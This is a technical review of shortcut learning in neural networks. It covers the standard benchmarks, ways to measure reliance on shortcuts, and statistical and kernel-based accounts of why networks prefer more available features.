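# What decides whether a neural network learns a shortcut feature or the intended one

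## What a shortcut feature is and how reliance on it is measured

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in a neural network's training data but does not predict it reliably for new inputs in deployment. The core feature is the one the designer intended the network to use, and it predicts the label in both settings. Training data often contain both features, and a network can often fit the data with either. Many papers call a shortcut feature a "spurious feature" and use "shortcut learning" to mean that a network comes to depend on one.

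The best-known test case is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images were made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. The correlation strength p is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, here 0.95. Those examples make up the majority groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the rest make up the minority groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

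Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, until it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. Most work on shortcuts reports this second measure, called worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

The average hides the failure because it gives most of its weight to the majority. If p is the majority's share of the training data, and a classifier scores A on the majority and B on the minority, its average on data with the training proportions is pA + (1 − p)B. At p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% right on average and every minority image wrong. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in their test set to measure the rare groups properly, but they reweighted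 the average to the training proportions. The same network could therefore score 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

### Why more test data of the same kind does not help

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the term its present use. They applied it to problems that other researchers had studied as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture). The terminology still varies. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses three terms in its title.

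Of the decision rules that fit the training data, only some also succeed on an i.i.d. test set, meaning fresh examples from the same distribution, and only some of those still succeed when the distribution changes. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes the i.i.d. test but fails after the change. In their toy example, a small network learned to distinguish stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all separated the two classes, so no i.i.d. test could have distinguished the three rules. Which rule counts as intended depends on what people want from the classifier, so the training data alone can't determine which features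 are shortcuts.

Testing on ordinary data can rank a model that relies on a shortcut above one that avoids it. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) predicted which of two optimization algorithms would do better on a given problem. Stretching the problem's objective values without changing their order does not affect these algorithms, but it reduced the predictor's R² (the share of variance explained) from 0.85 to 0.23. A predictor limited to features that the stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 both times, so it would have looked much worse than the first on ordinary test data.

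Tanaka and colleagues also formally define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries during training, and carries none during deployment. But if the core feature already determines the label in training, no other feature can add information, so none counts as a shortcut. Networks still come to depend on such redundant features, so many of the experiments need the looser definition given at the start.

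*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines two more terms. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right training label when used alone, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. A feature can be high in one and low in the other, so predictivity alone does not determine what a network will use.

### The standard test sets

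Four image collections recur throughout the literature.

| Test set | Label | Core feature | Shortcut feature | Shortcut in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | The bird | Water or land background | p = 0.95 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Hair colour | Gender | Few blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 images |
| Colored-MNIST | Digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Shape of the digit | Colour of the digit | p = 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.95 |
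| MNIST-CIFAR | Automobile or truck | Photograph in the lower half | Digit 0 or 1 in the upper half | p = 1, later also 0.99 and 0.95 |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and its correlation occurs naturally. On this dataset, Sagawa and colleagues' network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

The name Colored-MNIST covers at least two different problems. The original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), deliberately makes colour the better predictor in training. According to *Fishr* (2021), a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so digit shape can give at most 75% accuracy, while colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and 10% at test. Any method that only minimizes training error ought to use colour. The version in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026)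 has no such label noise, and colour agrees with the label in 95% of cases and shape in all of them. A network that relies on colour is therefore using the more predictive training feature in the original but the less predictive one in the later version.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Zero always goes with an automobile and one with a truck. Both halves predict the label perfectly, so calling the photograph "core" is a convention, based on the idea that it is the harder and more meaningful half. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) added versions with p = 0.99 and p = 0.95, and variants that replace the photograph with a second digit or an item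 of clothing.

Results on one of these sets do not always carry over to other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best of 22 training methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Waterbirds and CelebA were still among the more valid sets by the paper's criteria, which include agreement with other benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds is also better suited to testing networks trained on it than ready-made ones. *SpurLens* (2025) reports accuracy gaps for every multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text) it covers, but some of the errors may occur because the pasted birds look odd.

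### Three ways to measure reliance

The most direct measure of reliance on a shortcut is accuracy on examples where the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different classes. Worst-group accuracy usually measures this. With two classes, every wrong output on these examples matches the shortcut's class. With more classes, a wrong output may match neither feature's class, so *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) separately measures how often the output matches the shortcut's class.

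Tests of shape against texture use a ratio instead. The test images combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines "shape bias" as the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. The ratio leaves out every image on which the network gave neither answer, so a network that gave ten shape answers and five texture answers on a thousand images would still score 0.67.

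A second approach breaks the link between one feature and the label and measures the change in accuracy. Shah and colleagues replace the feature in each test input with the same feature from a randomly chosen example. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task drops to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature. If neither accuracy nor the output scores change, the network was not using it. Swapping the feature is safer than blanking it out because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a network that uses only the digit in the upper half of an image may treat an empty upper half as a "one", since ones have fewer white pixels than zeros.

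Tests that remove a feature are hard to compare because one manipulation may damage an image more than another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. They concluded that such networks depend on local shape, contrary to the older finding from images in which shape and texture conflict. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. They estimated how much each manipulation reduces the separation between categories and compared manipulations of equal damage. All five convolutional networks they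 tested then lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape. However, they also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion, so the reversal may be partly due to that change as well as to the matching. Part of the disagreement also arises because the tests measure different things. A conflict test measures which feature determines the network's answer when two features disagree, while a removal test measures how much ordinary accuracy depends on each feature.

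When both features are noisy, even the statistically optimal classifier gives the shortcut some weight, so neither number alone shows whether a network relies on it too much. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute the optimal classifier's reliance and subtract it from the network's.

The third measurement is how accurately a feature can be decoded from the network's internal values. An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, layer by layer, and a final linear layer turns the last list into a label. To decode a feature, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier to predict the feature from that last list, usually on data in which the core and shortcut features are uncorrelated. High accuracy means that the list contains information about the feature in a form that a linear layer could use.

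### Represented is not the same as used

Decoding and behavioural tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. With p = 1 in training, so that the network never saw an exception, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognize the birds, but its output was following the background. Much of that ability may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection. But networks trained from scratch on the stacked images at p = 1 had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though the core feature could still be decoded with high accuracy when the lower half held a digit or clothing. It could not be decoded with high accuracy when the lower half held a photograph.

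In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of bits with an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires combining bits nonlinearly. They could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. But they could also decode some features from untrained networks. In one dataset, they decoded shape and texture from a layer with random weights with over 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. A decodable feature is therefore not necessarily a learned one, so decoding accuracy after training should be compared with accuracy before training.

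Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measure the extra error that a network makes on clean data because its training data contained a shortcut, and split it into two parts. The first part is the error that disappears when the final classifier is retrained on clean data, which reflects a failure to use what the earlier layers represent. The second part is the error that remains, which they call core feature forgetting. They also divided networks at other depths and found that shallow layers mostly contribute by encoding the shortcut and deep layers by losing the core feature, with no single block of layers responsible for the whole effect. Last-layer retraining is also a practical repair, but it can only reduce the first part of the error.

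### Loss, margin and learning speed

Most explanations of why a network ends up with one feature rely on a few definitions. The two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the network's score f(x) for input x gives the predicted class. The example's margin, m = y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as a correct prediction becomes more confident. The cross-entropy loss for that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is large for confident mistakes and close to zero for confident correct predictions.

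Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. An example's influence on each step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on training, whichever feature the network used.

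The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights can keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten but doesn't move the decision boundary. To compare boundaries, we therefore fix the smallest margin at 1 and find the smallest weights that achieve it. The result is the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Shah and colleagues cite proofs that linear networks converge to this classifier when trained by gradient descent on data that a linear boundary can separate. Deep nonlinear networks have no such general guarantee.

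Margins describe where training ends up. To study the order in which a network learns things, theorists use the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For any two inputs, it measures how far a training step on one moves the network's output on the other. In a very wide network, the weights barely move from their starting values, so the kernel stays fixed and training has an exact solution. The kernel has eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of outputs across the training set (one could be, roughly, "positive on water backgrounds, negative on land"), and each has an eigenvalue λ. In the solution Lim and colleagues give for squared error, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If one pattern has λ = 10 and another has λ = 1, then when 1% of the error along the first remains, 63% remains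 along the second. Real networks are not infinitely wide and their kernels change during training, so experiments are needed to find out how much of this applies to them.

### Two features that both fit

The Waterbirds network could have reached perfect training accuracy by recognizing birds, or by using the background and memorizing the exceptions. An overparameterized model, one with enough parameters to fit every training example, can do either. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study the second possibility in detail in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. What determines which feature the network learns to use?

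Whether a network learns the shortcut or the intended feature depends partly on the data: how predictive each feature is, how available it is, and how complicated a rule it requires. It also depends on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, unlike the fully connected one they used, could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons. The training procedure matters too. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the images and the ResNet-50 but put a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

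## When using the shortcut is statistically correct

If the core feature is noisy, the shortcut may carry information about the label that the core feature lacks. In that case, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses both. Training is biased towards shortcuts only if it produces networks that use them more than this predictor does.

### Weighting features by their log-odds

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each input has a core feature c and a shortcut s, both either +1 or −1. The core feature agrees with the label with probability a and the shortcut with probability p, and their errors are independent given the label. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from the two features, so the logarithms add:

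log [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = c·log(a/(1 − a)) + s·log(p/(1 − p))

Each feature's weight is its log-odds of being right. The same formula gives the best weights for combining the votes of independent experts. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

At p = 0.95, the shortcut's weight is 2.94. A core feature with 80% accuracy has a weight of 1.39, so the best classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, and it is right in 83% of those cases. It therefore misclassifies the whole minority group, where the core feature alone would give 80% accuracy.

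With a core accuracy of 0.99, the core weight rises to 4.60, and the classifier follows the core feature whenever the two features disagree. The shortcut still affects the classifier's confidence, which is 99.95% when the features agree and 84% when they disagree. As the core accuracy approaches 1, the core weight grows without limit, and when the core feature is perfect, the shortcut adds no information.

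Weak core features can also add up. Three independent features that are each 80% accurate have a combined weight of 4.16, which is enough to override the shortcut when all three agree, but not when one disagrees with the other two.

In the original Colored-MNIST, the predictor that does best on the training data relies more on colour, the shortcut, than on digit shape. Shape has a weight of 1.10, and colour has a weight of 1.73 if the two parts of the training data are equally large. In the test data, colour usually disagrees with the label, so its correct weight would be −2.20. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) points out that a predictor that could adjust to the test domain would benefit from using such features. Here, predicting the class opposite to the one each colour indicated in training would give 90% accuracy, against 75% for shape.

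For continuous features, the weights depend on how noisy each feature is. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider a core feature and a shortcut that each equal the label plus independent Gaussian noise. The best classifier divides each feature by its noise variance and takes the sign of the sum. (The paper prints standard deviations instead of variances, which does not affect its argument.) A shortcut with four times the core feature's noise variance still gets a quarter of the core feature's weight, enough to change the output in borderline cases. As the core feature's noise approaches zero, so does the shortcut's share of the weight.

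### Noisy and fully predictive core features

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls core features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label, and partially informative otherwise. Fully informative features can still predict the label imperfectly. Suppose that annotators mislabel 20% of digits at random. If colour depends on the true digit, it doesn't help identify which labels are wrong, so the best predictor ignores it even though shape is only 80% accurate. If colour depends on the recorded label, as in the original Colored-MNIST, it does carry information about the mistakes, and the best predictor gives it some weight.

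Nagarajan and colleagues use a stricter condition, called "fully predictive" below, under which the core feature determines the label without error. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, place Waterbirds and CelebA in this category, since the bird's body determines the label in the first and hair colour determines it in the second. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels have fully informative core features, because people label the object and ignore its surroundings. They make an exception for blurred objects, where an annotator may rely on the background.

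These definitions describe the best predictor given unlimited data. With a finite training set, label noise can increase reliance on the shortcut even if that predictor stays the same. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse an overparameterized linear classifier trained on n examples whose labels flip at random with probability η. A classifier that uses only the core feature must memorize the flipped examples. One that uses only the shortcut must memorize every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label, which is (1 − p)(1 − 2η)n more examples. If the shortcut matches the true label in 95% of examples (p = 0.95), the core feature's advantage is 5% of the data when the labels are clean and 2.5% when a quarter of them are wrong. In simulations, label noise raised the error much more on the minority group than on the majority. On real benchmarks,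 however, the paper found no clear evidence that training methods robust to label noise do better than standard training.

Too little data can also make a shortcut useful, even without noise. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example in which the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The smallest weights that fit this example using the core features alone are 2 and 0, so the model ignores z₂. If the model can also use the shortcut, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s fits equally well and has a smaller norm. That model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, which is closer to the target when α is between 0 and 4 and further from it when α is outside that range. Khani and Liang also trained convolutional networks on three datasets, and removing the shortcut lowered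 average accuracy.

### How a penalty on large weights creates reliance

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) calculates how much a linear model relies on a shortcut when it has many features and limited data. Each input contains d core numbers x and d shortcut numbers s, all jointly Gaussian. The label y is a linear function of x plus noise that is independent of both x and s, so with unlimited data the best predictor gives the shortcut zero weight.

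Their measure of reliance is how much a model's output still varies with an image's original label when the background is kept but the object is replaced, for example when a truck from an unrelated image replaces a boat. This is C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y), where f is the model, x̃ is an independently drawn core feature (the new object), s is the shortcut (the background) and y is the original label. A model that ignores the shortcut has C = 0. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on data with independently drawn backgrounds is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so C = 0.6 implies an error of at least 0.4.

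With more examples than weights and no penalty, least squares gives C = 0 on average. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when weight is spread over correlated features. For example, splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 halves the penalty.

When n and d are both large and of similar order, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to

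θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps only the shortcut coordinates. The effective penalty τ grows with λ and solves 1 − λ/τ = tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)/n. A toy case with one core number and one shortcut number, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, shows how the formula behaves:

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Reliance C |
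|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Reliance first rises as weight moves from the core feature to the shortcut, then falls because a heavy penalty shrinks every weight.

Two properties of the covariance also matter. The first is how much the shortcut still varies once the core feature is known, which in the toy case is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The smaller this leftover variation, the harder it is to tell the two features apart. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's own covariance, which is large when the shortcut varies mainly along a few directions, as a plain blue background does. Bombari and Mondelli treat this eigenvalue as a measure of the shortcut's simplicity. Their upper bound on C rises with the eigenvalue and falls as the leftover variation grows. C itself changed in the same way in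 their simulations, though the bound does not prove that it must.

### The trade-off with ordinary test loss

Some reliance on the shortcut improves predictions on ordinary test data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that raising the penalty λ slightly above 0 lowers the test loss. If the core numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance, and there are enough examples per feature, test loss is lowest at a λ where C is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data therefore selects a model that relies on the shortcut, even though the true relationship does not involve it.

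In simulations with d = 400 and n = 2,000, reliance was close to zero for very small penalties. Around λ = 0.1, increasing the penalty lowered the test loss but raised C, which peaked near λ = 1. The pattern was similar on 1,000 coloured images of zeros and ones, with C peaking near λ = 10. Colour matched the digit in about 93% of these training images according to the paper's appendix, though a figure caption implies 98%.

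A third experiment used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Bombari and Mondelli treated the central 22-by-22 square as the core feature and the border as the shortcut, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the border. This reduced the share of the border's variance along its main direction. Reliance on the border fell and the ordinary test loss rose, as the theory predicts. But the noise also destroys information in the border, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity.

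### From linear regression to overparameterized models

The same analysis covers random-features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when the number of random features N grows sufficiently faster than n, such a model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty of

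λ̃ = 2d·μ̃²/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²N).

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃² the nonlinear part. The first term stays positive when λ = 0, so a nonlinear activation acts like a ridge penalty even without an explicit one. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the tanh activation gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the unpenalized model relied on the shortcut. An almost linear activation gives about 0.005, and the model's reliance on the shortcut was close to zero.

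Two-layer networks with both layers trained also relied on the shortcut at λ ≈ 0, on the coloured digits and CIFAR-10. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem does not cover these networks because it requires a fixed first layer and an odd activation function, and they used ReLU, which is not odd. The equivalence also means that the random-features model behaves like a linear one in this regime, so it cannot explain a preference that depends on learning nonlinear features.

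*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about larger networks. It compares penalized linear classifiers fitted to the final-layer representations of trained networks with and without whitening, a transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance. An ordinary penalty on the weights favours high-variance directions, and whitening removes that advantage. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, perhaps because negation is not a high-variance feature.

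Whitening does not remove the weight that a shortcut should have when the features are noisy. In a synthetic problem with p = 0.9, noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both features, and both features on the same scale, the theorem from Holstege and colleagues gives limiting weights of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the shortcut. The best linear least-squares predictor has the same weights. The shortcut's weight goes to zero as the noise goes to zero.

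### Reliance that the statistics do not explain

When the core feature fully predicts the label, the best predictor doesn't need a shortcut, yet Sagawa and colleagues' networks relied on one in both Waterbirds and CelebA. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same failure in linear classifiers on tasks they designed to be easy to learn.

Puli and colleagues reproduced it with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate, the core feature, equalled the label exactly. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, so it had fewer weights than examples and was not overparameterized. It classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of around 10⁻⁹, so the optimizer had not got stuck. But on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. Using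 the core feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on both sets. The shortcut was less predictive than the core feature and added no information to it, but its values were ten times as large.

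## Feature availability: scale, redundancy and kernel eigenvalues

In Puli and colleagues' example, the shortcut's only advantage is its scale. Scale is one of several properties that affect how easily a network can use a feature. Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could vary such properties without changing how well each feature predicts the label.

### Separating availability from predictivity

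Each example starts from a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature z₁ and a shortcut feature z₂. Each feature equals the label times a constant, μ₁ or μ₂, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which equals Φ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04.

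The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = a₁z₁u₁ + a₂z₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are random directions of length 1. The factors a₁ and a₂ are the features' amplification. Amplification stretches the noise together with the signal, so it leaves predictivity unchanged. It also covers redundancy: copying a feature into 16 coordinates makes its part of the input four times as long, which is equivalent to an amplification of 4.

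A second manipulation, nesting, passes one feature's part of the input through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the rest. The input still contains the feature's information, but a model must undo those layers to recover it.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test the trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers. If ŷ is the network's answer, +1 or −1, then

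reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z₂)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z₁)|.

The reliance score is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance score minus that of the optimal classifier, which is linear for these data.

A network can have a positive bias and still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, for example, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would therefore follow the core feature more than the shortcut. When the predictivities are equal, the optimal reliance is 0, so any positive bias means the network prefers the shortcut.

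### When availability outweighs predictivity

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and was trained with squared error on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature even if it was less predictive. The pattern was the same when Hermann and colleagues changed the noise correlation to 0.4 or 0.8.

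They then kept the data fixed and varied the network. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. Every network trained for 100 epochs, so this result does not show whether the larger bias in deeper networks would persist with longer training or whether these networks only learn the core feature more slowly. When the two features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks, which had relatively little. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

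Nesting had a similar effect. When both features were equally amplified, networks preferred a shortcut near the surface to a core feature nested beneath several random layers.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varies a feature's difficulty without changing its scale. The feature is a parity, which is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is even or odd. Longer bit strings make the subset harder to find. Transformers did better with noisy parities and worse with long ones, while fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. Availability therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the data, although the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the other networks and were trained with different settings.

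### The number of pixels a feature covers

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already found that a feature's size in an image affects whether a network prefers it. They drew ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) and gave each class two of them, so that either one identified the class. They then trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and tested it on images that combined features from different classes.

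Wolff and Wolff found that the network's preference for a feature rose linearly with the number of pixels the feature covered. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. When features were the same size, they saw no preference for colour, shape or texture. The network preferred a feature less when they varied its hue, made it more like another class's feature or left it out of some training images.

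Hermann and colleagues combined this idea with their two hidden numbers, which now set the colours of a square (the core feature) and a circle (the shortcut). When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias toward the circle rose as the circle grew from one to five times the square's area. With a circle four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive.

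Pixel counts also affect tests of trained networks. Wolff and Wolff tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the usual images in which shape and texture conflict. Among its answers that matched either cue, 78.6% followed texture. Masking the texture outside the object's outline reduced this to 33.7%, and also halving the object's size reduced it to 12.3%. The network's weights were the same throughout, so these figures depend on how much of each cue a test image contains and cannot show which feature training favoured.

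### Backgrounds in Waterbirds

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 Waterbirds images, fixing the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the background conflicted with the bird fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. They found a similar result on CelebA when the task was to predict the dataset's "attractive" tag and smiling was the shortcut.

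They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird, since predictivity could not explain the difference. But their comparison uses an optimal classifier that identifies the bird feature perfectly, which a network trained on 1,200 images probably cannot do. Some of the network's excess reliance on the background may arise because it had too few examples to learn to recognize birds.

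A more direct test altered the images themselves. Accuracy on conflicting images rose when Hermann and colleagues:

- enlarged the bird
- removed patches of the background
- turned the background grey
- filtered out its fine detail
- covered it with noise

They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet features and a newly trained final layer, although pretraining reduced its reliance on the background. These manipulations isolate availability less cleanly than amplification does, because removing, blurring or covering a background destroys some of the evidence about whether it shows land or water. This lowers the background's predictivity as well as its availability.

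### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with a very wide two-layer network, whose behaviour the NTK describes. Their derivation has four steps.

1. **Reduce the input to two numbers.** The kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so the 100-dimensional embedding makes no difference. The input becomes (a₁z₁, a₂z₂).

2. **Let the noise shrink to zero.** Each class then collapses to a point. One lies at m = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and the other at −m.

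3. **Find the kernel's eigenfunctions.** These are the eigenvectors' counterparts for a continuous distribution of inputs. A linear network has only one with a nonzero eigenvalue, proportional to the dot product m·x. For a ReLU network, the kernel is ‖x‖‖x′‖h(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs and h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π. Hermann and colleagues replace h(u) with the quadratic (815/3072)(1 + u)². This kernel has two eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues. One is again proportional to m·x, and the other takes the same value at x and −x.

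4. **Rescale each feature slightly and see how the output changes.** They multiply the features by factors b₁ and b₂, recompute how much of each eigenfunction the output contains, and measure the cosine similarity γ between the old and new outputs. The sensitivity ζᵢ to feature i is a derivative of γ with respect to bᵢ, taken at b₁ = b₂ = 1. If the first-order derivatives are equal for both features, they compare the second-order ones, and so on.

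In the linear network, rescaling can only make the single eigenfunction larger or smaller. The shape of the output stays the same, γ remains 1, and all the derivatives are zero. Hermann and colleagues therefore call linear networks unbiased.

In the ReLU network, rescaling changes the proportions of the two eigenfunctions. If it turns the point m through a small angle θ, the similarity falls by about θ⁸/512. To leading order, θ is the same whichever feature changes, so the first eight derivatives do not distinguish the features. The ninth does:

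|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)/‖m‖¹⁸.

Only the bracket a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² can be negative. The network is thus more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation, aμ. To determine whether this is also the more available feature, Hermann and colleagues take the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂).

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature, and a negative sign means the reverse. If μ₁ = μ₂, the sign is positive whenever the amplifications differ. With μ₁ = 1.28 for the core feature and μ₂ = 1.04 for the shortcut, the network is biased towards the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. At a ratio of 1.1, the shortcut is more available, but the network is still biased towards the core feature.

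### How far the sign rule can be trusted

The assumption of vanishing noise is the furthest from the experiments, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are only about 1.28 from zero. Without noise, both features predict the label perfectly, so the constants μ₁ and μ₂ measure how far apart the classes are and no longer how predictive each feature is.

The kernel is also simplified, because the formula for h describes a network that trains only its second layer. Training both layers adds another term. The quadratic approximation simplifies the kernel further by keeping only two eigenfunctions. Hermann and colleagues tested that approximation by fitting both the quadratic kernel and the original h to 50 training examples, and the signs followed the same pattern. However, the noise in this test had a standard deviation of only 0.01.

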